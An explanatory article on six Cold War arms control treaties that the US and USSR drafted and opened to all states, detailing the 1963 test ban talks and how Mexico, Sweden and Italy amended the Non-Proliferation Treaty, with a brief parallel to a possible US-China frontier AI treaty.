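# Treaties drafted by great powers and then opened to all states

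## What is a treaty drafted by great powers and opened to all states?

Between 1963 and 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union, sometimes with Britain, agreed on the text of six arms control treaties and then invited every other state to join. The Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The Outer Space Treaty (1967) banned weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) was meant to limit the number of nuclear-armed states to five. Treaties on the seabed (1971), biological weapons (1972) and environmental warfare (1977) followed. Environmental warfare is the hostile use of techniques that change natural processes, such as seeding clouds to wash out an enemy's roads.

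The drafting powers settled these texts. The other states joined treaties they did not control, though some of them managed to change parts of the text first. The United States and China could in principle write a binding treaty on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in the same way. They would then face the same question as Washington and Moscow in the 1960s about who else would join and why.

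### The five steps

In its full form the method runs like this:

1. The drafting powers agree on a text, or most of one, in private.
2. They table it in a wider forum where other states have seats.
3. The other members propose changes, and the drafting powers accept some of them.
4. The United Nations General Assembly endorses the result in a resolution.
5. The treaty opens for signature by all states.

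The list is an idealisation, and the earliest of the six treaties fits it worst. The Americans, the British and the Soviets agreed the text privately. They signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963 and opened it to all other states on 8 August, according to the American government's list of signatures and ratifications, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. No committee revised the text, and the General Assembly did not vote on it before it opened.

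The Outer Space Treaty came closer to the full sequence, but its forum was the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The General Assembly adopted the text on 19 December 1966, and the treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967, according to the UN space office's list, *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2020). *Legal Restraints in Modern Arms Control Agreements* (1972), a law journal article, recounts an exchange that shows how limited revision could be. In July 1966 Iran's delegate pointed out that the Soviet and American drafts reserved only celestial bodies for peaceful uses, and suggested amending them to cover outer space as well. The superpowers had intended this distinction, and no such amendment followed.

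The method is distinctive because great powers draft the text. Private talks don't set it apart, since most treaties involve some. A joining state can lobby for changes while the text is before the forum, if it has a seat there. After that, it can only join the treaty or stay out.

### How a state comes to be bound

The General Assembly's endorsement gives a treaty political weight but does not bind any state to it. Each state takes on the treaty's duties individually, through a formal act such as ratification or accession.

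A state usually signs a treaty first. If the treaty also requires ratification, as all six did, signing shows that the state intends to join but does not yet bind it to the treaty's terms. The signatory does take on one modest duty, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes as refraining, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It later accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it. The interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs, and it can last many years. According to the party list in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), Ireland signed and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the same day, 1 July 1968. Egypt also signed that day but did not ratify until February 1981. Japan signed in February 1970 and ratified in June 1976.

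A state that did not sign a treaty can accept it by accession after others have negotiated and signed it, with the same legal effect as ratification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed for signature when it entered into force, and states have ordinarily joined by accession since then. China acceded in March 1992 and France in August of that year, although both already had nuclear weapons when the treaty opened for signature. Former colonies could also join treaties by succession, in which a new state takes over a treaty that its former ruler had accepted. Zambia told Washington in January 1965 that it was still bound by the test ban treaty because Britain had ratified it while responsible for Zambia's foreign relations.

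The depositary is the government, organisation or official that keeps the treaty, receives the formal documents of ratification and accession, and notifies the other parties of them. Treaties with many parties usually give this job to an international organisation or to the UN Secretary-General. The test ban, outer space and non-proliferation treaties each named the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union instead, because some joining states did not recognise one another.

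A treaty binds no state until it enters into force, and its drafters set the conditions for that. The test ban needed only the ratifications of its three original parties, and it took effect on 10 October 1963, the day they deposited them. Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires ratification by the three depositaries and by forty other signatories. Under both clauses, the drafting powers were the only particular states whose ratification was necessary.

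Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning one that is not a party, unless that state consents. For obligations, Article 35 also requires that the parties intend to create one and that the third state accept it expressly and in writing. The convention entered into force only in January 1980, after all six treaties, but according to the United Nations guide, its drafters were mostly writing down customary law, the rules that states had long accepted as binding.

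This is why accession matters so much to the method. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree between themselves that no further state should build a nuclear bomb, but that would not have bound India or Brazil. They could press a state that stayed out, reward it for joining, or refuse to trade nuclear material with it, but they could not accuse it of breaking a treaty it had never accepted.

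Drafters choose whether to open a treaty to all states. If a treaty has no clause on accession, an outside state can join only if the negotiating states agree. The convention defines these as the states that took part in drawing up and adopting the text, a definition reproduced by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. By writing "all States" into the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the drafting powers gave up the right to choose which states could join.

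A state that joins cannot edit the text, but it may enter a reservation, which is a declaration that excludes or alters a provision for itself. It may not do so if the treaty forbids this or the reservation would contradict the treaty's purpose. Guatemala, Kuwait, the Philippines and South Korea had a different concern when they ratified the test ban. Their statements, preserved in the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* list, said in effect that sharing a treaty with a government did not mean recognising it.

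### The Geneva committee

Four of the six treaties passed through one body in Geneva. It grew out of the Ten-Nation Committee on Disarmament of 1960, in which the two Cold War blocs faced each other with nobody in between. In 1962 eight more states joined, all of which declared themselves neutral or non-aligned, as the Acronym Institute's *Conference on Disarmament* relates, and the body became the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. Its membership was as follows:

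| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Western | United States, Britain, Canada, Italy, France (seat empty) |
| Eastern | Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Romania |
| Neutral or non-aligned | Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden, United Arab Republic (Egypt) |

France never took up its seat, so the committee of eighteen had seventeen working members. China had no seat. Two of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would recognise as nuclear powers were therefore absent from the committee, where most of the bargaining over the treaty took place.

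The United States and the Soviet Union chaired the committee jointly and continued to do so after it changed its name, as Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on Disarmament* notes. The co-chairmen's influence is fairly clear from the committee's account of its work in 1966, the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament* (1966). The members reconvened that January on the co-chairmen's recommendation. When they adjourned in August, they left the co-chairmen to set the date for reconvening, after consulting all the other members. The co-chairmen also met separately to discuss the schedule and "certain substantive questions", and only they signed the report.

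The committee's other members also contributed. In August 1966 the eight non-aligned states submitted joint memoranda on a comprehensive test ban and on non-proliferation. Italy commented on the American and Soviet draft non-proliferation treaties, which Canada had already compared in a chart. The United States had tabled its draft in August 1965, and the Soviet Union had sent its own to the General Assembly that September. The two powers had not settled on a common draft, and the committee held 52 plenary meetings in 1966 without reaching specific agreement on this or any other measure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened less than two years later, after the co-chairmen had agreed on a text. One year's record is thin evidence, but it suggests that the committee could improve a superpower draft only after the two powers had agreed on one in private.

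In 1969 the committee took in more members and became the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, which sat until 1978. Today's Conference on Disarmament descends from it, though its seating and rules have changed a good deal. It started with 40 members, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and now has 65, including all five nuclear-weapon states. According to UNODA's *Conference on Disarmament*, the presidency rotates among the members every four weeks and the conference works by consensus. A joint American and Chinese draft would have no permanent co-chairmen there to guide it, and any of the 65 members could hold it up.

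### Two other ways to make a treaty

The Vienna Convention itself came out of a much more open procedure. In December 1966 the General Assembly decided to convene a conference of plenipotentiaries, meaning delegates with authority to act for their governments, and invited the UN's member states. According to the United Nations (2008) history of the convention, the conference was to sit in 1968 and again in 1969. By default, such a conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, so a great power can lose a vote on an article it cares about, though it can also decline to ratify the treaty.

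A coalition of smaller states can also draft a treaty without the great powers and then invite them to join. In February 1967 Latin American governments signed a treaty in Mexico City to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, with protocols for outside powers. *Legal Restraints in Modern Arms Control Agreements* reports that by late 1971, 22 states had signed the treaty, and the United States and Britain had ratified the protocol meant for nuclear powers. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a majority of the world's states adopted in 2017, was a bolder attempt, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

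### The six treaties compared

| Treaty | Drafting powers | Wider forum | Opened | Entered into force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | None | 8 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 125 (May 2026) |
| Outer Space Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space | 27 January 1967 | 10 October 1967 | 116 (January 2025) |
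| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | Geneva committee | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 191 (July 2022) |
| Seabed treaty | United States, Soviet Union | Geneva committee | 11 February 1971 | 18 May 1972 | about 95 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | United States, Soviet Union, after a British first draft | Geneva committee | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | 189 |
| Environmental warfare convention | United States, Soviet Union | Geneva committee | 18 May 1977 | 5 October 1978 | just under 80 |

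Party counts can vary slightly by source. The Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* gives 125 parties for the test ban, while UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) gives 126. The UNOOSA document also gives the figure of 116 for the Outer Space Treaty. Small differences can easily arise because three governments each keep a list. South Yemen, for example, acceded to the test ban in Moscow in 1979, but the Washington list mentions this only in a note. The 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty include North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties and four states that have signed but not ratified it, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The figures for the seabed and environmental warfare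 treaties are approximate.

The same two governments led the drafting of all six treaties, but membership ranges from under 80 to 191, so joint drafting cannot by itself explain how many states joined. The treaties also gained members at different times. *Legal Restraints in Modern Arms Control Agreements* cites American figures that leave out East Germany and two Soviet republics. By that count, the test ban already had 105 parties by October 1971, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had 70. Since then the test ban has gained about 20 parties and the Non-Proliferation Treaty about 120.

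## How was the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty negotiated and joined?

The three drafting powers took nearly five years to agree on the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. For most of that time they were trying to write a comprehensive ban that would have covered underground explosions too. Most of the states that now belong to the treaty signed it in its first nine weeks.

### The dispute over inspection

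The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in May 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. The United States was unlikely to agree because of its commitments in Europe. Kimball and Boese (2003) judge in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that both sides' proposals in those years were mainly propaganda.

Serious negotiations began in late 1958. That summer, an international conference of experts had concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a comprehensive ban, and recommended an international organisation that could carry out inspections if needed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing when the talks began and did not resume for nearly three years. France did not take part in the talks and exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

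The talks stalled over inspection. Other countries detect an underground explosion mainly by its tremor, but earthquakes cause tremors too. The Americans argued that instruments could not always distinguish the two, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet government replied that each country's own instruments were good enough and that inspectors would be spies. The talks collapsed in May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. They resumed in the spring of 1961 and soon stalled over the same issue.

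Other states can detect explosions in the air, in space and under water from outside the testing state's territory, as Schwelb (1964) pointed out in *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law*. A ban limited to these environments could therefore do without inspectors, as Western governments saw early. They proposed a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests in April 1959, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September 1961 President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed atmospheric testing, said it would accept only a comprehensive ban. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

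### The Western draft of August 1962

On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain submitted two complete draft treaties to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, one for a comprehensive test ban and one for a partial ban. The American delegate, Arthur Dean, explained them the next day to a subcommittee of the three nuclear powers. The committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962) records the subcommittee's discussion.

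Under the comprehensive draft, a commission of fifteen states (four Western, four from the Soviet bloc and seven others) would run an international staff and oversee detection stations, and could send inspectors to a limited number of unexplained events each year. The partial draft had no verification system and ran to four pages, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Draft treaty* (1962). Dean said the partial draft would not take long to negotiate.

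He gave three reasons for wanting the ban: it would slow the development of weapons, reduce radioactive fallout, and discourage other countries from starting nuclear programmes, because none of the existing nuclear powers had carried out its first test underground. The third reason mattered a great deal to states that had no nuclear weapons or had only just acquired them.

The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected both drafts. He argued that a treaty outlawing three kinds of test would implicitly legalise the fourth. The British delegate, Joseph Godber, replied that underground tests would be as legal as before, which seems right. Kuznetsov's military objection was harder to answer. He quoted Dean's remark, made eleven days earlier, that even small underground tests could produce big military results. The nuclear powers did go on testing underground for three more decades.

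In April 1962, the eight non-aligned members of the committee had proposed, as a compromise, an international commission of scientists to look into suspicious events. The Soviet Union accepted their memorandum as a basis for agreement, and Godber maintained that the Western comprehensive draft came close to it. The commission was never created, because the 1963 treaty had no inspections for it to arrange. The eight did not take part in the talks that produced the treaty.

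### Ten days in Moscow

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he could accept two or three inspections a year after all. The United States wanted more, and the two governments were still negotiating the number when Khrushchev changed his position on 2 July 1963 and said a partial ban was feasible.

The American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev in the Kremlin on 15 July. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev withdrew the earlier offer at once and would not accept even a single inspection. Khrushchev said that an assurance that inspectors would not spy was like a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. Harriman saw no use in arguing. He and Hailsham said that their governments preferred a comprehensive ban but would accept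 a ban in three environments as a first step.

The negotiators chose which treaty to pursue in one afternoon. Khrushchev then handed over a short Soviet draft, and Harriman gave him copies of the somewhat longer Western draft of August 1962. The next day the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, went through the Western draft and accepted much of it, according to Harriman's report to Washington in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*. The American team kept using the Western draft as its reference. In *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, Harriman and Fisher went through the draft's preamble and six articles in order, listing what remained to be settled.

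| Subject | Western draft, August 1962 | Treaty as initialled, 25 July 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Banned | Banned |
| Underground tests that spread radioactive debris abroad | Banned | Banned, with a sentence saying this does not prejudice a comprehensive treaty |
| Helping another state to carry out a banned test | Banned | Banned |
| Explosions for peaceful purposes | Allowed if all original parties agreed | No exception |
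| Withdrawal | On three listed grounds, after requesting a conference | On each party's own judgement, with three months' notice |
| Amendment | Two thirds of the parties, including all original parties | A majority of the parties, including all original parties |

Most of what the treaty forbids therefore came from a text proposed eleven months earlier. The main Soviet contributions were the wording on withdrawal and much of the preamble. For the preamble, the Americans put together a "package deal", as Harriman and Fisher called it in *Telegram 224 from Moscow, July 19*, based on parts of the Soviet draft that they thought acceptable.

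The amendment article gave each of the three original parties a veto over any change to the treaty. The veto was in the Western draft, and Gromyko said on 16 July that he had no objection to it. The negotiators then discussed whether the other parties should vote by two thirds or by simple majority, but they never disputed the veto. The other states that would be subject to it took no part in the talks. In 1991 the veto doomed an attempt to extend the ban to underground tests.

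### Peaceful explosions for a right to leave

The hardest bargaining concerned two Western clauses that Gromyko wanted to remove. One allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, and the other allowed a party to withdraw. Gromyko said that the clause on peaceful explosions would add another loophole to a treaty that already exempted underground explosions, and that the withdrawal clause would make a bad impression on the public.

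Harriman cared much more about the right to withdraw, because of China. He told Gromyko that Washington would feel differently if the Soviet Union could promise that China would join within a reasonable time, or would not become a danger that forced the United States to resume testing. Gromyko could give no such assurance. Harriman also needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and he doubted he would get them without a right to withdraw.

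Washington had already approved giving up peaceful explosions in exchange for a withdrawal clause, and by the evening of 17 July Gromyko seemed ready to accept the trade, according to Harriman in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Disagreement over the clause's wording then nearly wrecked the deal. The Soviet version let a state leave because of "extraordinary circumstances", while the Americans wanted the clause to name nuclear explosions as the only ground. The State Department told Harriman in *Telegram From the Department of State* that the Soviet wording would make the treaty "totally illusory", since any party could cancel it on 90 days' notice for any reason.

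The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* shows that Harriman hinted on 19 July that the talks might break down over this. Gromyko replied that naming explosions would single out some state as a likely violator. He added that everyone would understand what the broader words referred to.

The Americans and Soviets settled the wording of the withdrawal clause through translation. By 22 July the Soviet text tied the extraordinary circumstances to the contents of the treaty. According to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*, Harriman proposed keeping the Russian and changing the English, so that "circumstances" became "events" and "contents" became "subject matter". This gave the Americans their link to nuclear testing without changing the Soviet sentence. The clause is looser than the 1962 draft because each party decides for itself whether such events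 have put its supreme interests at risk.

Harriman did not quite give up on allowing peaceful nuclear explosions. Khrushchev had talked to him about canals and reversing the flow of a river, and the United States was thinking about a new canal across Panama. Gromyko agreed that any party could propose an amendment later, without committing himself to support it. The Americans preferred a simple majority for amendments partly because it would make one allowing peaceful explosions easier to pass.

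### The non-aggression pact and the missing French

Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the NATO and Warsaw Pact alliances. Gromyko raised it repeatedly and asked for both agreements together. Harriman and Hailsham said that they had instructions to negotiate a test ban and could not commit their allies without consulting them. They also wanted any pact to protect Western access to West Berlin. Harriman recorded in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23* that Gromyko told them this would mean burying the pact.

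The Soviet side eventually accepted a paragraph in the communiqué, which appears in The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963). The three governments promised to inform their allies and consult them about continuing the discussion, but no pact followed.

Khrushchev settled for little, and Harriman guessed on 18 July that he wanted the treaty for his quarrel with Beijing over the leadership of world communism. Harriman thought Khrushchev would try to isolate China by getting as many countries as possible to join, and that the subject was highly emotional for poorer countries. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes this theory. It is an American diplomat's reading of Soviet motives after three days of talks, but it fits Gromyko's agreement on 22 July that the three powers should work together to bring other countries in.

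France was absent from the talks, although it was a nuclear power and an ally of two of the drafters. The Soviet draft mentioned France by name, and Harriman said it would be very embarrassing to discuss such a text without the French present. Khrushchev agreed on the first day to remove the reference, but reserved the right to reconsider if France went on testing. Harriman also asked about China at that meeting, and Khrushchev responded by looking around the table and asking where China was.

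Harriman and Fisher worried that the article on the treaty's authentic languages would offend France, either by omitting French or by including it when France was not a party. They considered leaving the article out, but the Soviets would not drop it, and only the English and Russian texts are authentic.

Washington also considered offering President Charles de Gaulle nuclear assistance in return for French support. The State Department's list of documents for *July 1963* includes a memorandum to Kennedy on the proposed offer, dated 22 July.

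### Who signed, and how fast

Twenty-four states signed in London alone on 8 August, the day the treaty opened to other states, according to the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List*. All eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee had signed there by 2 September, although none had taken part in the Moscow talks.

By Schwelb's count, the treaty had 105 signatories besides the original three when it entered into force on 10 October. He called them "governments or authorities claiming to be governments" because they included East Germany and Taiwan. The true figure is probably 106, since Schwelb listed Cyprus among the states that had not signed, but the British list records it as signing on the first day.

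On 18 November, the British foreign secretary told Parliament that France, China, Albania, Cuba, Cambodia, Saudi Arabia, Guinea, Congo (Brazzaville), the Central African Republic and the royalist government of Yemen had still not joined the treaty (Hansard, 1963). North Korea and North Vietnam had not joined either.

Ratification was slower. India and New Zealand ratified on 10 October, but the UK government's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1964) shows that only twelve states besides the original parties had ratified in London by early December. By Schwelb's count, 28 of the 105 had ratified in at least one depositary capital by 20 February 1964. Some states took decades to ratify. Argentina signed on 9 August 1963 and deposited its ratification in London in November 1986, and Pakistan followed in March 1988.

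### Why France and China refused

At a press conference on 29 July 1963, de Gaulle argued that the agreement left the American and Soviet arsenals as dangerous to the world as before and would not divert France from building its own deterrent. Two days later the Chinese government issued a statement calling the treaty a fraud. It accused the three powers of trying to consolidate their nuclear monopoly while remaining free to test underground, and proposed a conference of all countries to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons.

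Both governments wanted to test, so they had an obvious interest in saying this, but the complaint about monopoly had some substance. Khrushchev told Harriman on 15 July that there had already been enough tests and that more were hardly necessary. Harriman believed that no country could become a nuclear power without testing in the atmosphere. If he was right, the drafting powers were giving up tests they could largely do without, while asking China to give up the bomb. Kennedy had also won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an extensive programme of underground tests.

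China and France had not joined the treaty, so they did not break it by testing above ground. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested above ground, on and off, until 1980. France did so until 1974.

### Why joining cost most states so little

By contrast, almost every other state had no nuclear tests to stop and no plans for any. Its main duties were to prevent banned explosions on its territory and not to help anyone else carry one out. Godber was promoting the partial ban when he said in 1962 that "no country would be making a sacrifice". He was wrong about China, but his claim was accurate for most of the governments that signed.

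The lack of verification also made the treaty easier to join. Under the 1962 draft of a comprehensive treaty, parties would have had to cooperate with an international commission, provide sites for detection stations where needed and contribute to an annual budget. The 1963 treaty required none of this, and a state could withdraw on three months' notice.

Governments also had some reason to sign the treaty, because fallout alarmed people all over the world and signing was an easy way to be seen opposing it. Cleaner air depended on the countries that were testing, and other countries would get it whether or not they signed.

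Some states stayed out even though they had no tests to give up, including Albania, Cuba, North Korea and North Vietnam. Albania had sided with China in its quarrel with Moscow, and for a government in that position, joining would have been politically damaging for reasons unrelated to testing. The Central African Republic, which acceded in August 1965, may just have been slow.

Dean and Harriman had also overestimated how much joining would restrict a state that might one day want the bomb. India signed on the first day and ratified on the day the treaty took effect. In 1974 it exploded its first nuclear device underground, where the treaty allowed tests.

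## How much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did other states change before it opened?

Other states changed a good deal of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it opened, but not its central ban. In December 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union privately settled Articles I and II, which bar states with nuclear weapons from passing them on and other states from acquiring them. No other government managed to change those articles afterwards. Mexico, Sweden, Italy and others shaped much of the text on peaceful nuclear energy, disarmament, regional nuclear-free zones and the treaty's duration.

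Much of the detail comes from a declassified history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which led the American side of the negotiations. It is an insider's account, but it is frank about the proposals that American diplomats blocked.

### Two drafts and a quarrel about NATO

The rival drafts of 1965 differed mainly over whether West Germany could share in NATO's nuclear weapons. The American draft forbade nuclear powers to transfer weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state. This left room for the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet that would carry nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, including West Germany. It also allowed what American officials called the European option, in which a future European federation would inherit British or French weapons. The Soviet draft also banned transfers to groups of states, and Soviet diplomats made clear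 they meant this to rule out the fleet.

The American draft encouraged safeguards but did not require them, and the Soviet draft left them out. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

Britain and Canada, both American allies, wrote their own drafts. Britain's would have ruled out the European option, and Canada's included compulsory safeguards and security guarantees. The Americans persuaded Britain not to submit its draft. In 1966 the Americans also stopped India from proposing a non-aligned draft that would have called for nuclear disarmament and an end to producing nuclear material for weapons.

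The non-aligned states had more success in New York, where the General Assembly adopted their resolution 2028 in November 1965. It called for a treaty without loopholes and with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Both superpowers supported the resolution, though neither accepted the view of many non-aligned states that the treaty should come with concrete disarmament measures. The resolution gave other governments an agreed standard for judging the drafts.

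### The private settlement of 1966

By the summer of 1966 the American arms control agency had concluded that the Multilateral Force was dead. That September Secretary of State Dean Rusk discussed the treaty in New York with the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko. According to the Soviet record of their talks, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Gromyko insisted that the treaty also ban transfers to alliances, because a non-nuclear state could otherwise gain access to the weapons as a member of one. Rusk answered that the United States would never hand over its weapons and that only its president could order their use.

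By then the two governments agreed on most of the substance but not on the words. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, told the Soviets that openly accepting their language would rub salt in the wound, since it would publicly forbid the NATO fleet. In December they agreed that each nuclear-weapon state would promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". An alliance is a recipient, so this ruled out the fleet without mentioning it. Gromyko had also said that the treaty should list only what it prohibited, so the text could leave out the American weapons already based in allied countries.

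Rusk suggested that once the two governments agreed, the members of the Geneva committee might discuss the text in New York. Gromyko preferred to start with only the willing nuclear powers, as in the test ban talks, and keep the committee informed. The two governments more or less followed Gromyko's approach.

The NATO allies knew about the talks but had not seen the wording. When they saw it, the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, publicly attacked Foster. After several months the Germans accepted the articles in return for American interpretations, which Foster gave the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, in April 1967. Under these interpretations, the treaty did not deal with allied consultations on nuclear planning or with American weapons on allied soil, so it did not prohibit either. It also would not stop a federated Europe from succeeding to the nuclear status of one of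 its members.

Roshchin replied only that unilateral interpretations would not bind his government. The Americans later persuaded the West Germans not to press Moscow for a clearer answer, because a Soviet rejection would have wrecked the treaty. They had obtained a favourable reading of the articles but no change to the text.

### The draft of August 1967

On 24 August 1967 the co-chairmen gave the committee separate but identical drafts, because the Soviet Union would not agree to a joint one. Article III had a heading, "International Control", but no text. The drafts set no time limit on the treaty. They mentioned disarmament, regional nuclear-free zones and nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes only in the preamble, which mostly set out aims and principles.

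Other states had already influenced parts of this draft. The State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), written for governments outside the committee, traced the idea of an article on peaceful nuclear energy to the new Latin American treaty. It also credited the committee's non-aligned members with suggesting the form of the preamble's declaration on ending the arms race.

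The Americans presented the text as open to change. President Lyndon Johnson's *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (1967) said that all governments could consider the draft and that the committee would negotiate on it. American embassies told other governments that nobody was yet committed to it, and that states without a seat on the committee could send comments to the co-chairmen. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency described what followed as "an avalanche of amendments".

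| Subject | Draft of 24 August 1967 | Treaty as opened on 1 July 1968 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer and acquisition (I, II) | Banned | Unchanged | – |
| Safeguards (III) | Blank | Compulsory for non-nuclear-weapon states, which may negotiate them singly or together | The co-chairmen, West Germany and its neighbours |
| Peaceful nuclear energy (IV) | A right to develop it and exchange information | Also a duty to cooperate, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states | Mexico |
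| Peaceful explosions (V) | Preamble only | A separate article | Mexico |
| Disarmament (VI) | Preamble only | A duty to negotiate in good faith | Mexico, Sweden |
| Regional nuclear-free zones (VII) | Preamble only | A separate article | Mexico |
| Reviews (VIII) | One conference after five years | More at five-year intervals if a majority asks | Sweden |
| Duration (X) | Unlimited | 25 years, then a conference on extension | Italy, West Germany, Japan |

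### What Mexico, Sweden and Italy obtained

Mexico's amendments had the greatest effect. Its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, presented them on 19 September 1967, and the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967) records their wording. He argued that states giving up nuclear weapons for good should have a right to the scientific benefits of the experiments they were renouncing. He therefore wanted to turn several of the preamble's promises into legal duties.

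On disarmament, he accepted that demanding specific measures from the nuclear powers would amount to opposing the treaty. He said they could promise to try to reach agreements with one another, but not that they would succeed. Under his article, each nuclear-weapon state would "pursue negotiations in good faith with all speed and perseverance" towards further agreements. The article listed the subjects of these agreements, including an end to all nuclear tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the elimination of existing stocks.

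The co-chairmen kept the requirement to negotiate in good faith but dropped the references to speed and perseverance and the list of measures to be negotiated. They also extended the duty from the nuclear-weapon states to all parties, so Article VI obliges Ireland, as well as the United States, to negotiate on ending the nuclear arms race.

After the revised draft appeared on 18 January 1968, Alva Myrdal of Sweden said the obligations in its Article VI were considerably weaker than those in Mexico's version (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting*, 1968). She asked for only two additions to the article, the phrase "at an early date" and the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". The co-chairmen accepted both and refused every other change to the article. They also accepted a new paragraph in the preamble recalling the test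 ban treaty's aim of ending all nuclear tests.

The co-chairmen accepted Mexico's article on regional zones in full, which mostly meant moving a sentence from the preamble into the body of the treaty. They made one significant change to its article on peaceful nuclear explosions. Mexico wanted non-nuclear states to request help with these explosions through an international body, so that they would not depend on the goodwill of a nuclear power. The co-chairmen added the option of a direct arrangement between two governments.

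The review clause began as a 1965 American proposal for a review conference, which the Soviet Union accepted only in exchange for its own clause on amendments. Sweden then secured further conferences after the first. West Germany, Romania and Spain had wanted these to take place automatically every five years, but the co-chairmen insisted that a majority of parties ask for them. The co-chairmen also accepted a British proposal that reviews cover the aims in the preamble, which still contained most of the language on disarmament.

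The 25-year term was a compromise with American allies. Italy, West Germany and Japan objected to giving up nuclear weapons indefinitely, and Italy proposed a fixed term, with 15 or 20 years in mind. Early in 1967 the Italians and Japanese had also suggested a right to leave if five years passed without progress on disarmament. Rusk and Foster told the Italians that Moscow would never accept it.

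The Americans then proposed a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue. They also wanted to give each party an explicit right to leave after that conference. The Soviets struck this out, and the Americans accepted the deletion in return for Soviet agreement on safeguards.

### The safeguards article

Article III took longest, and the co-chairmen negotiated it outside the committee. The main difficulty was Euratom, the nuclear agency of the European Economic Community, which already inspected civilian plants in France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The Soviet government considered this self-inspection by allies and wanted the IAEA to inspect the plants instead. The West Germans and Italians feared that IAEA inspectors would spy for commercial rivals, and that France, which did not intend to sign, would avoid IAEA inspection. They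 also thought a second inspectorate might break up Euratom.

At the end of August 1967, two American and two Soviet officials went through the competing texts informally. Roshchin then offered a compromise he had not yet shown to Moscow. Foster (1967), in *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, reported that the two men had agreed on the "utmost discretion" to avoid leaks. The new text let states make agreements with the IAEA "individually or together with other states". It did not name Euratom, but both sides understood that this wording would let Euratom negotiate for its members.

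The allies took two months to respond. In October the Euratom states agreed on five principles, chiefly that the IAEA should verify Euratom's inspections rather than duplicate them. On 2 November the Americans gave Roshchin a revision that reflected the allies' concerns. He disliked its first sentence, so the Americans put three versions to their NATO allies. West Germany would accept only the November text and Italy would accept none of the versions, so the November text had the widest support.

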